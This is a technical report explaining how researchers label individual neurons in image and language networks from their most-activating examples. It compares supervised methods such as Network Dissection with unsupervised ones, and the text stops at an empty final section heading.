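# Explaining Neurons from Their Most-Activating Examples: Supervised and Unsupervised Methods

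## Neurons, activating examples and the two families of methods

Neuron labelling is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training on examples. Some parts of a trained network respond roughly to dogs, stripes or the past tense, although no programmer assigned them these roles. Neuron labelling aims to find and name such parts. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs, collect those on which one neuron is most active, and name what they have in common. Methods differ mainly in where the name comes from. Some take it from concepts that people have already marked in the inputs, and others from a second model that can match or describe the inputs without such marks.

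### What a neuron is

A neuron is a single unit of a network whose output on a given input is one number, its activation. It multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), the previous layer's outputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has three negative weights, which give a sum of −3.018 and an activation of 0. The weights are fixed after training, so the activation then depends only on the input.

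Researchers developed most of these methods on convolutional networks, a kind of image network in which each unit applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image. The unit's output is therefore a grid of numbers, called an activation map, with high values where the image contains whatever the unit responds to. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, use "neuron" for a single element of this grid, while Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use it for the unit with its whole grid, which engineers also call a channel. The second usage is more common in work on labelling, and this report uses it from here on. Some methods need one number per image, so they have to reduce the map to a single value. Oikarinen and Weng do this by taking the mean over all positions.

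Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current ones are transformers, whose layers have two parts: an attention part that carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part that processes each token's vector separately. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, place the neurons in the feed-forward part, which computes

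h = act(h̃ W₁) W₂

where h̃ is the vector that attention delivers for one token, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and act is a fixed function such as ReLU. The intermediate result act(h̃ W₁) is a list of numbers, typically four times as long as h̃, and each entry is the activation of one neuron. The neuron fires on a token when its entry is positive. A sentence of twenty tokens thus gives twenty activations for each neuron, and a most-activating example is a particular token in its context, not a whole document.

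### Why anyone wants names for neurons

Developers mostly judge a network by its score on a test set. Räuker and colleagues argue that a good score does not guarantee that the network has learned an adequate solution, because test sets rarely cover all the conditions of use and can miss harmful biases. Labels for a network's internal parts can help an auditor decide where to look for such problems. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022), which introduced a labelling method called MILAN, demonstrates three uses for these labels. The first is analysis, such as measuring how much a classifier depends on neurons for particular kinds of feature. The second is auditing, where MILAN found neurons sensitive to human faces in networks trained on images with blurred faces. The third is editing. Some neurons in an image classifier responded to written text that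 happened to appear with certain classes, and deleting them made the classifier more robust.

Researchers can also test a unit's label causally. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment on a scene classifier in which switching off a single unit labelled "snow" cut accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 per cent. This result gives causal support for the label, which pictures of snow that activate the unit cannot provide.

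People do inspect neurons by hand, but even a small language model has too many to inspect them all this way. GPT-2 XL, which is small by present standards, has 307,200 neurons of the kind just described. At one minute each, a person working day and night would need about seven months. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues labelled all of them automatically in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023).

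### The procedure in four steps

A convolutional network that sorts photographs by type of place might have a neuron that responds to crosswalks, without anyone knowing this yet. Nearly every labelling method would approach this neuron as follows.

1. Run the probing dataset through the network. The probing dataset is the collection of inputs on which researchers observe the neuron; it need not be the data on which the network trained. Let it be 10,000 photographs of streets, rooms and landscapes. The network's weights do not change during this step.

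2. Record the activations. Each photograph xᵢ yields an activation map A(xᵢ), and a summary function g, such as the mean, turns the map into one number. The neuron's behaviour on the dataset is then a list of 10,000 numbers, q = [g(A(x₁)), …, g(A(x₁₀₀₀₀))]. Methods that need to know where in the picture the neuron was active keep the maps as well.

3. Select the examples. Sorting the list brings the highest values to the top, and the fifteen photographs there all show a road junction with white stripes across the asphalt. Some methods keep only such a handful. Others also keep photographs on which the neuron was silent, for contrast, or weigh the whole list.

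4. Assign a label. Something has to turn fifteen photographs into the word "crosswalk". The photographs also share asphalt, kerbs, daylight and parallel white bars, so the evidence allows several names.

The fourth step is ambiguous in practice. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the labels from its automatic method with labels that people had given to the same units. The method labeled one unit in a scene-classifying network "crosswalk", while a person labeled it "horizontal lines". Both labels may fit the top examples equally well, but they lead to different predictions about a ladder or a Venetian blind, and only testing the unit on inputs like these could decide between them.

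Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied the procedure to a real neuron of this kind. They trained a network to recognise ten types of scene, ran 1,370 photographs through it and recorded the 64 neurons of one late layer. For neuron 1, a reasoning program compared the human object annotations of photographs that strongly activated it with those of photographs that barely did, and returned "cross_walk". They then retrieved 186 new crosswalk pictures from Google Images, and 165 of them (88.7 per cent) activated the neuron. So did 28.9 per cent of the pictures retrieved for all the other labels. Dalal and colleagues suspect that other things found on roads also activate the neuron. They also noticed bushes in several of the unexpected pictures, and when they searched for "bushes, bush", a lower-ranked candidate from the same program,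 48 per cent of the resulting pictures activated it. Crosswalks therefore nearly always activate the neuron, but the label "crosswalk" leaves out much of what else does.

Researchers can also synthesise strongly activating examples instead of searching a dataset for them. Feucht and Bau trace this approach to Dumitru Erhan, who proposed in 2009 to start from an arbitrary image and adjust its pixels step by step in the direction that raises the activation h(x). The aim is to approach x* = arg max h(x) with ‖x‖ = ρ, a condition that fixes the overall size of the pixel values so that the image cannot be brightened without limit. According to *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), newer versions adjust the text prompt of an image generator instead of the pixels. Synthesis is not limited to what a dataset happens to contain. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered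 Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) illustrates this limitation of natural examples with aeroplanes. If every plane in the dataset is in the sky, the examples cannot show whether the neuron responds to planes or only to planes in the sky. However, La Rosa and colleagues also point out that synthesised images can be abstract and that two runs may give different images for the same neuron. Räuker and colleagues cite evidence that natural examples can be better at helping people to predict a neuron's responses. Synthesised images also still need to be labelled with what they show.

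### One question, two families

The first three steps don't require anyone to label what the inputs contain. Methods differ at the fourth step, where supervised methods need human annotations of which concepts occur in the probing inputs and unsupervised methods do not.

A concept is a property that people can name and recognise in an input, such as "dog", "striped" or "past tense". Published definitions tend to suit one family or the other. La Rosa and colleagues, whose own method is supervised, define a concept as a set of related features that someone has annotated in a sample, so a property that nobody has annotated is not a concept. Feldhus and Kopf, who survey methods that write free-form descriptions, define it more broadly as a human-understandable description of a pattern that the model has learned to represent. This broader definition fits both families.

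For the imagined neuron, a supervised method needs people to have already labeled the objects in the 10,000 photographs, perhaps outlining each one. A program can then look up what the top fifteen have in common. Network Dissection, the best-known supervised method, measures how much the outlined regions overlap with the regions where the neuron is active. An unsupervised method starts from unlabeled photographs. It might use CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to find the word that best fits the neuron's pattern of activity, or have a captioning model describe the top examples. For a language model, Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 pieces of text with a neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 produced a short explanation.

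Supervised methods require the labour of annotating images. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, call it a strong assumption that a comprehensive set of concepts with labelled images will be available. If "crosswalk" is missing from the annotators' list, no supervised method can return it. Oikarinen and Weng's method is not supervised, but it also chooses each label from a fixed list, of 20,000 common English words. They can add a concept to that list by typing it, whereas adding one to a supervised method means finding and marking it in the images. The annotations do provide a record of what the inputs contain that is independent of any other model.

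### Where the line blurs

Human language plays some part in every unsupervised method. CLIP learned to match images and texts from pairs that people had put online. Those people weren't annotating a probing dataset, but the way they described images influences every label that CLIP helps to choose. MILAN depends on human descriptions more directly, since its captioner was trained on descriptions that people wrote for the top examples of some 20,000 neurons. It needs no annotations for a new neuron's examples, so it counts as unsupervised on the question above, but Oikarinen and Weng stress its dependence on a curated dataset when they distinguish their own method from it. A later version of Network Dissection also depends on human labels indirectly. It no longer needs people to outline regions in the probing images because it uses a segmentation model, a network that divides images into named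 regions, but that model was trained on annotated images.

A method that uses a language model can still be supervised. Dalal and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a source of labels. They gave it only lists of the objects that human annotators had tagged in the activating and non-activating photographs, and asked it to propose what set the two groups apart. This use of GPT-4 is supervised because the prompt is built from human tags. *LINE*, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, starts out supervised and then becomes unsupervised. It first scores the neuron on fifty images from each of 1,000 human-labelled ImageNet classes. A language model then proposes further concepts, which the method tests on generated pictures that nobody has annotated.

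Researchers use "supervised" and "unsupervised" in several ways. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, calls an analysis supervised when sample data define its concepts in advance, and unsupervised when it mines the concepts from the network. Unsupervised analyses in this sense include image synthesis and the clustering of activations, which need not produce a word. Dalal and colleagues call a method "label-free" when it requires no annotations of the images, though it still labels neurons. The network under study may also have been trained with or without supervision, but this doesn't affect how the naming method is classified. Bau and colleagues, for example, applied their fully annotated method to networks that had learned without human labels, by solving image puzzles or colouring in photographs. From here on, "supervised" and "unsupervised" refer only to whether the naming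 method uses concept annotations of the probing inputs.

### When one name is not enough

Both families are meant to produce a label that covers what the examples share, but sometimes the examples share very little. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in the MILAN paper was active on dog faces and on cupcakes, and MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. Räuker and colleagues warn that interpretations of such neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete, and that attackers can exploit these neurons to make a network fail. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. How and why polysemantic neurons form was still an open question when Räuker and colleagues wrote. However, Feucht and Bau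 report work on language models that found middle-layer neurons specific to a single property, such as text being Python code, alongside early-layer neurons that fired on many different short word sequences.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around the problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations a as a sum of directions,

a ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

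where b is a constant, the directions d usually outnumber the layer's neurons, and on any one input only a few of the coefficients z differ from zero. Researchers call the directions latents, or features, and hope that each will stand for one concept where a neuron stands for several. Since a latent has one coefficient per input, just as a neuron has one activation, the four steps apply to it unchanged. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), for instance, uses one labelling approach both for channels of convolutional networks and for latents of autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations. Whether latents are better units of explanation than neurons is in dispute. Feldhus and Kopf cite negative results from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a layer's activations, with labelled examples, to detect a concept chosen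 beforehand.

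## Choosing which inputs represent a neuron

Every labelling method works from a selection of the neuron's activations on the probing dataset. Researchers have to choose how to turn an activation map into one number, how much of each input to keep, and how far down the list of inputs sorted by activation to go. These choices are made before any annotation or language model is used, and they can change the label.

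### From a map to one number

The usual ways to reduce a channel's map to one number are to take its mean or maximum. Networks also use both operations internally to shrink their maps. *Comparison of Methods Generalizing Max- and Average-Pooling* (2021) describes the maximum as preserving the most prominent features and the mean as smoothing.

Choosing between the maximum and the mean of the activation map can reverse the order of the examples. Suppose each map has 7 × 7 positions. A photograph with a small, distant crosswalk has the value 9.8 at one position and 0 at the other 48, so its maximum is 9.8 and its mean is 0.2. A photograph of a striped carpet has the value 1 everywhere, so its maximum and mean are both 1. The crosswalk ranks first by the maximum, but the carpet ranks first by the mean. In general, the mean favours things that fill the picture. The maximum can find small things,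 but a single stray value is enough to bring a picture to the top.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) used the mean of each neuron's activation map, as they had in CLIP-Dissect. The mean suits the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, a common type of image network, because the network itself averages each map there before classifying the image. Averaging therefore discards only the positions, which the classifier never receives. Earlier layers do pass on where the activation occurred, and Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that ignoring location hinders their method there.

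### Whole inputs, regions and tokens

A whole photograph contains much that the neuron did not respond to, so researchers can crop a rectangle around the peak of the activation map or mask everything outside the active region. Network Dissection, for example, enlarges the map to the size of the image by interpolation and marks the pixels where the map exceeds a threshold. However, a deep neuron's value at one position can depend on a wide area around it, so a crop that shows only white stripes may leave out the road that helped to activate the neuron. Similarly, a token's activation depends on other tokens, so researchers usually show the token inside an excerpt.

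A method can also rank positions instead of images. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) ranks every position of every image (or every token, for a vision transformer) in one list and keeps the k highest. It aims to split polysemantic neurons into units with one concept each. The same image can appear several times among the k, which is useful if its regions show different concepts. But this repetition can also reduce variety, since one picture with a large dog might take many of the k places.

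### Three rules for selecting examples

The simplest rule is to take a fixed number of the most-activating examples. MILAN uses the top 15 images, and Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 the top five text excerpts. A second rule is to take a fixed top percentage of all activation values. A third is to take every input that exceeds a set fraction of the neuron's maximum activation. Dalal and colleagues count images that reach at least 80 per cent of the maximum as positive examples and those that reach at most 20 per cent as negative ones.

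The table applies these rules to an invented neuron and ten photographs. The quantile is 40 per cent because the usual 0.5 per cent of ten values would be less than one value.

| Photograph | Activation | Three highest | Top 40 per cent | Fraction of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk from above | 10.0 | kept | kept | positive |
| Crosswalk at night | 7.9 | kept | kept | unused |
| Crosswalk with a crowd | 7.6 | kept | kept | unused |
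| Ladder | 7.4 | – | kept | unused |
| Venetian blind | 4.1 | – | – | unused |
| Hedge beside a road | 3.9 | – | – | unused |
| Motorway | 1.8 | – | – | negative |
| Kitchen | 0.6 | – | – | negative |
| Bedroom | 0 | – | – | negative |
| Sky | 0 | – | – | negative |

The three photographs with the highest activations suggest "crosswalk". The top 40 per cent also include the ladder, which makes "parallel bars" the better description. The fraction rule keeps only one positive example, because the second-highest activation, 7.9, is just below the cut-off of 8.0. Without the photograph from above, the maximum would be 7.9 and the cut-off 6.32, and the rule would keep both remaining crosswalks and the ladder. One extreme value can therefore determine what the fraction rule selects. However, the rule adapts to how often a neuron responds strongly, whereas taking a fixed number returns three photographs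 even for a neuron that responded to none of the ten.

Network Dissection conventionally sets its threshold τ so that P(a ≥ τ) = 0.005, where a ranges over the neuron's activations at all positions in all images. This selects the top 0.5 per cent of positions, which is different from selecting the top 0.5 per cent of images. With 10,000 images and 49 positions in each, about 2,450 of the 490,000 activations pass the threshold. They could fill 50 images completely or be spread across 2,450 images, with one in each.

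A cut-off can be gradual. Oikarinen and Weng's preferred version of CLIP-Dissect gives each image a probability between 0 and 1 of belonging to the top set. Images with lower probabilities affect the label less, and those with probability 0 don't affect it at all. In practice, the method uses the 100 most-activating images. This version gave the best results of the four ways of comparing neurons with concepts that Oikarinen and Weng tried.

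The cut-off also affects real labels. La Rosa and colleagues took 100 random units and widened the selection in steps from the top 0.5 per cent of activations to the top 50 per cent. Colours became more common among the labels and objects less common. They conclude that neurons respond to different concepts at different levels of activation. They reject the alternative explanation that wider selections mark larger regions and so favour concepts that cover a lot of the image, because colours and objects have similar average areas in the annotations but only colours became more common.

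### What negative examples add

The top examples usually fit several labels, and negative examples, on which the neuron activated barely or not at all, can rule some of them out. "Asphalt" fits all fifteen crosswalk photographs, but it is a poor label if the neuron doesn't activate on many other photographs of asphalt.

The reasoning program of Dalal and colleagues makes this comparison explicit. It takes a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples and a hierarchy of about two million classes, and looks for a description that is true of everything in P and nothing in N. Usually no description is perfect, so the program ranks candidates by

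coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|

where Z₁ contains the positive examples that description E fits, and Z₂ the negative examples that it correctly excludes. Suppose there are 10 positive and 40 negative photographs. "Road" fits all 10 positives but also 30 negatives, so its coverage is (10 + 10)/50 = 0.40. "Crosswalk" fits 9 positives and only 2 negatives, and scores (9 + 38)/50 = 0.94. Without the negatives, "road" would win by ten to nine.

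The formula can give a bad description a high score when negatives greatly outnumber positives. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a description that fits no photograph still scores 0.99. High coverage is therefore weak evidence on its own. For the real crosswalk neuron, Dalal and colleagues found a coverage of 0.993 for "bushes, bush", although fewer than half of the new pictures of bushes activated it.

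The choice of negatives also matters. A bedroom does little to separate "crosswalk" from "horizontal lines", since neither label fits it well. A Venetian blind that does not activate the neuron would count against "horizontal lines". The 80 and 20 per cent rule leaves out everything in between, including the blind at 4.1 in the table, so the program never receives some of the most informative cases. For GPT-4, Dalal and colleagues reduced the negatives further, to one image per scene class, because the prompt could not hold the object tags of all the negative images.

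Adding images that don't activate the neuron highly does not always help. In CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng also tried labeling neurons by the cosine similarity between a neuron's activations on all images and CLIP's scores for a concept. This worked poorly, and they suspect that it gives too much weight to these images.

### How much of a neuron's work the top examples cover

A label for the top examples would be nearly complete if the neuron affected the network's output mainly on those inputs. In their 2024 paper, Oikarinen and Weng tested whether this is so by ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation with 0 and measuring what changes. For an image x with correct class y, they define the impact of neuron k as

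Iₖ(x, y) = (ΔAccₖ(x, y) − ΔLₖ(x, y)) / 2

ΔAccₖ is a score divided by the number of images the full network classifies correctly. The score is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the neuron, −1 if it does so only without it, and 0 otherwise. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network assigns a lower probability to the correct class. ΔLₖ is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it, divided by the full network's total loss. A positive impact means the neuron helps.

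Suppose the full network gets 40,000 images right and has a total loss of 40,000. Without the neuron, the network misclassifies one of those images, and the loss on that image rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Then ΔAcc is 1/40,000, ΔL is −0.4/40,000, and the impact is 0.7/40,000.

Top Impact is the share of a neuron's total impact that falls on its most-activating images:

TIₖ(β) = (sum of |Iₖ| over the top β|D| images) / (sum of |Iₖ| over all images)

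Here |D| is the number of images and β is the fraction included, starting from the highest activations. The sums use absolute values, so the neuron's harmful effects count as much as its helpful ones. If every image mattered equally, TIₖ(β) would equal β.

Oikarinen and Weng removed the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the effect on the ImageNet validation images, which they ranked by mean activation. The table gives the average Top Impact for each part of the network, from earliest to latest.

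| Part of the network | β = 0.0003 | β = 0.002 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv 1 | 0.054% | 0.319% | 2.743% | 12.42% | 55.23% |
| Layer 1 | 0.084% | 0.454% | 3.526% | 14.80% | 59.49% |
| Layer 2 | 0.110% | 0.574% | 4.160% | 16.53% | 62.08% |
| Layer 3 | 0.268% | 1.369% | 8.654% | 28.28% | 76.85% |
| Layer 4 | 0.319% | 2.007% | 13.59% | 39.38% | 84.55% |
| All neurons | 0.258% | 1.522% | 10.22% | 31.42% | 77.46% |

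MILAN uses 15 images (β = 0.0003), which account for about 0.25 per cent of the impact. CLIP-Dissect uses 100 (β = 0.002), which account for about 1.5 per cent. MILAN's share is small because it uses so few images, even though each has eight to nine times the impact of an average image. Oikarinen and Weng describe the impact as distributed "quite evenly across all inputs". That description fits the first layer, where the top half of the images accounts for 55 per cent of the impact, better than it fits layer 4, where the top tenth accounts for 39 per cent.

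The method may also spread the impact somewhat. Setting an activation to zero removes the neuron's ordinary background level as well as its strong responses, and later layers may have adapted to that level. Small changes on thousands of ordinary images add up because taking absolute values stops them from cancelling out. Replacing the activation with the neuron's mean, as Oikarinen and Weng do in another test in the same paper, might give a different distribution.

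La Rosa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with another experiment. They grouped activations into five ranges, masked one range at a time and measured the percentage of the network's predictions that changed. From the lowest range to the highest, the figures were 9.7, 12.9, 12.3, 11.6 and 13.8 per cent. Masking only the activations above the usual 0.5 per cent threshold changed 12.9 per cent of predictions. These results show that the network uses the lower ranges. They don't show that a single moderate activation matters as much as a single high one, because the figures aren't adjusted for how many activations each range contains.

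The lowest activation range is a partial exception. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), its labels are often combinations of colours and backgrounds, such as "Sky OR Blue", and most neurons share them. These "unspecialized" activations therefore reveal little about how neurons differ.

### Why moderate activations can matter

The ablation results are partly explained by the fact that most neurons have far more moderate activations than extreme ones. A moderate activation can also determine the network's answer in cases where a high one would make no difference. Suppose a neuron adds half its activation to the score for "street". On a picture where its activation is 10, it adds 5 points, but buildings and traffic lights also add to the score, and "street" leads the next class by 12. Without the neuron, "street" still leads by 7, so the answer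 stays the same. On a less typical picture, the activation is 2, the neuron adds 1 point, and "street" leads by only 0.6. Removing the neuron puts "street" 0.4 points behind, which makes the answer wrong.

A neuron's moderate activations may also come from different things than its highest ones. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activations of neurons in layer 4 into eight equal ranges and plotted the ImageNet classes of the images in each range. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The existing methods they compared named only the snow, and using more top examples would not help unless they included some of the dogs. One remedy is to label several activation ranges separately. Another is Oikarinen and Weng's Linear Explanations method, which describes the whole range as a weighted sum of concepts.

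### When top examples are enough

Neuron 140 in the same layer is a simpler case. It responds at different levels to different kinds of birds, so "bird" would be a reasonable label based on the top examples alone. Researchers can check whether a neuron is like this by also looking at a few images from the middle of its activation range.

Top examples can also be enough when the question is narrower. An auditor who wants to know whether any neuron responds strongly to human faces can learn this from the top images, whatever else the neuron does. Bağcı and colleagues use top examples to find multiple concepts for a single neuron, and note that using more examples (a larger k) may capture more concepts. Another reason to stay near the top is that, according to evidence cited by Oikarinen and Weng, people often understand a neuron's very highest activations but quickly have difficulty as the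 range widens.

The evidence favours using inputs from more of the neuron's activation range when a label should describe its general behaviour. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether concepts were present in images sampled from across the dataset, then compared their answers with the neurons' activations. Linear Explanations did best overall on two vision models. The choice of examples may not be the only reason, since Linear Explanations can also use several concepts where many competing methods use one.

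## Matching a neuron to one human-annotated concept

Network Dissection labels a neuron "lamp" if its highest activations tend to fall on regions that people have marked as lamps. It therefore needs a large set of images in which people have marked the regions showing each of many concepts.

### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues assembled such a dataset, Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". It merges five existing collections of annotated images. A program added colour labels by giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

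| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part of an object | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

Bau and colleagues count 1,197 concepts in total. The category counts add up to more, presumably because some words occur in several categories. To merge the collections, they combined synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", excluded 29 overly general words (such as "machine" for a car), and kept only concepts with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel marked "left front cat leg" in a source collection has the labels "cat", "leg" and, if the cat is black, "black" in Broden.

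Broden's scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, so they can show that a neuron is active in the right images but not that it is active in the right part of them.

### From activation map to label

The method only runs the network forwards and needs no further training. For a neuron k, it works as follows.

1. Run every image x in Broden through the network and record the activation map Aₖ(x).
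2. Find the threshold Tₖ that only 0.5 per cent of the neuron's activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations. A late layer may have only 14 × 14 positions for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so the method fills in the pixels between them by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the nearest values.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches Tₖ. The result is a binary mask Mₖ(x), which is 1 on the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere.
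5. Compare this mask with the annotation mask L_c(x) of every concept c by computing their intersection over union (IoU).
6. Label the neuron with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that this exceeds 0.04. Otherwise the neuron gets no label.

The formula for the fifth step is

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where the vertical bars mean the number of pixels. The numerator counts pixels that are in both masks, and the denominator counts pixels that are in at least one. The sums include only images with annotations in the concept's category. Otherwise, a striped shirt in a photograph that nobody had annotated for textures would count against "striped".

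Suppose a neuron is active on 400 pixels, the concept "crosswalk" covers 600, and they share 200. The union is 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 pixels, so the IoU is 200/800 = 0.25. Suppose also that "road" covers 2,000 pixels and shares 300 with the neuron. Its IoU is 300/2,100, or about 0.14. "Crosswalk" is the better match even though more of the active pixels are on road, because the 1,700 road pixels where the neuron is inactive enlarge the union.

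### How much overlap earns a label

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. In the example, "crosswalk" would pass with only 39 shared pixels (39/961 ≈ 0.041), less than a tenth of the pixels where the neuron is active. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical critique, objects that the cut-off is unexplained and that even the best examples shown reach an IoU of only about 0.30. It also notes that only a small fraction of the neurons in a ResNet pass it.

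Scores are low partly because the method fixes the size of the active region. IoU can't be higher than the smaller area divided by the larger one. If a neuron is active on 0.5 per cent of the pixels and a concept covers 5 per cent, the highest possible IoU is 0.10, even if every active pixel is on the concept. A score of 0.04 would be a loose match, though well above the 0.005 or so expected if the two regions were unrelated. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many neurons get labels but not how networks rank against each other. This supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't make any one label more reliable.

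Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgment. They used AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to classify scenes. Paid online raters looked at 15 images, with the regions that most activated a neuron highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only neurons for which people had already agreed on a description. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, also gives the types of concept involved.

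| Layer | Neurons people could interpret | Colours and textures | Objects | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

In the last layer, raters accepted 75 per cent of the automatic labels for object neurons and 90 per cent of the human descriptions. For texture neurons, of which there were only 23, they accepted 39 per cent of the automatic labels and 96 per cent of the human descriptions. The automatic labels are therefore much more trustworthy for objects in late layers than for textures or for anything in the first layer. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden, whose colours and textures adequately describe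 only a minority of the neurons there.

### Differences between layers and networks

The table also shows that early layers mostly respond to colours and textures, while the last layer mostly responds to objects. To compare whole networks, Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts label at least one neuron in a layer. They called these unique detectors, so ten lamp neurons count as one. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly centre on one object. This may be because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects.

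The number of unique detectors depends partly on the number of neurons. When Bau and colleagues widened the last layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 neurons, they found many more unique detectors at similar accuracy, but widening it to 2,048 added few more. Zhou and colleagues report that VGG had the most unique detectors relative to layer size.

The training task also affected which detectors a network learned. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its inputs contained no colour. A network's accuracy was a poor guide to which detectors it had or how many. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but greatly reduced the number of detectors.

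### Rotating the axes

In 2017 it was unclear whether it was meaningful to label single neurons. At each position in an image, a layer of 256 neurons produces 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Earlier work had found that random directions in this space, which correspond to weighted mixtures of neurons, were as easy to interpret as single neurons. If so, being able to label a neuron would not distinguish it from a random mixture of neurons.

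Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation Q to the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. Each of the 256 new units was a mixture of the old ones, and together they carried the same information. The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors. With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell steadily as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. Both lost detectors, and the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

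The rotation doesn't have to affect what the network can do, because the next layer can undo it. If the original network computes g(f(x)), where f is the part up to the rotated layer and Q is the rotation, then g(QᵀQf(x)) gives the same answers. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers from scratch, accuracy reached 51.9 per cent without the rotation and 51.7 per cent with it. Two networks can therefore be equally good at a task while one has far more neurons that match a human concept.

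A theorem in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) suggests why the axes might be special. ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately. The theorem implies that reordering the neurons or multiplying them by positive numbers has the same effect before ReLU as after it, but that no other invertible linear change before ReLU, including a general rotation, can be matched by a linear change after it. In a test on small image classifiers, random rotations before ReLU reduced accuracy more than reordering and rescaling did, even after the later layers were retrained. The axes therefore have a special role in the computation, but each axis may not correspond to something people can name. The experiment also compared neurons only with random mixtures, so directions that researchers deliberately search for, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder,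 could still match concepts better than neurons do.

### Replacing the annotators with a segmentation model

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the later version of Network Dissection, which uses a segmentation model to produce the concept masks and raises the share of activations above the threshold from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The rest of the procedure is much the same.

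The segmentation model has a fixed vocabulary of 1,825 concepts. Most are halves of objects, because the vocabulary includes the top, bottom, left and right half of each of its 335 object classes. The model learned from ADE20K, a collection of scenes that people annotated in detail, so the method still needs dense labels, as Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) point out in *Concept-Monitor*. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, instead use open-vocabulary segmentation, which accepts any concept a user types in.

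The masks also contain errors. The segmentation model's average IoU with human annotations was 23.4 per cent for objects, 28.8 per cent for parts and 54.2 per cent for materials. A neuron's score measures its agreement with these masks, so a low score may result from segmentation errors rather than from the neuron's behaviour.

A label with a low IoU can still be useful, because a neuron can detect fairly well whether an object is present without outlining it accurately. One neuron in a scene-trained VGG-16 was labelled "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09. The training data included scenes such as "runway" and "hangar" but no label for aeroplanes. Bau and colleagues tested the neuron on ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on, by classifying a picture as an aeroplane if the neuron's highest activation exceeded 23.4. This rule was 85.6 per cent accurate at telling the two aeroplane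 classes from the others, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

### Switching neurons off in a classifier

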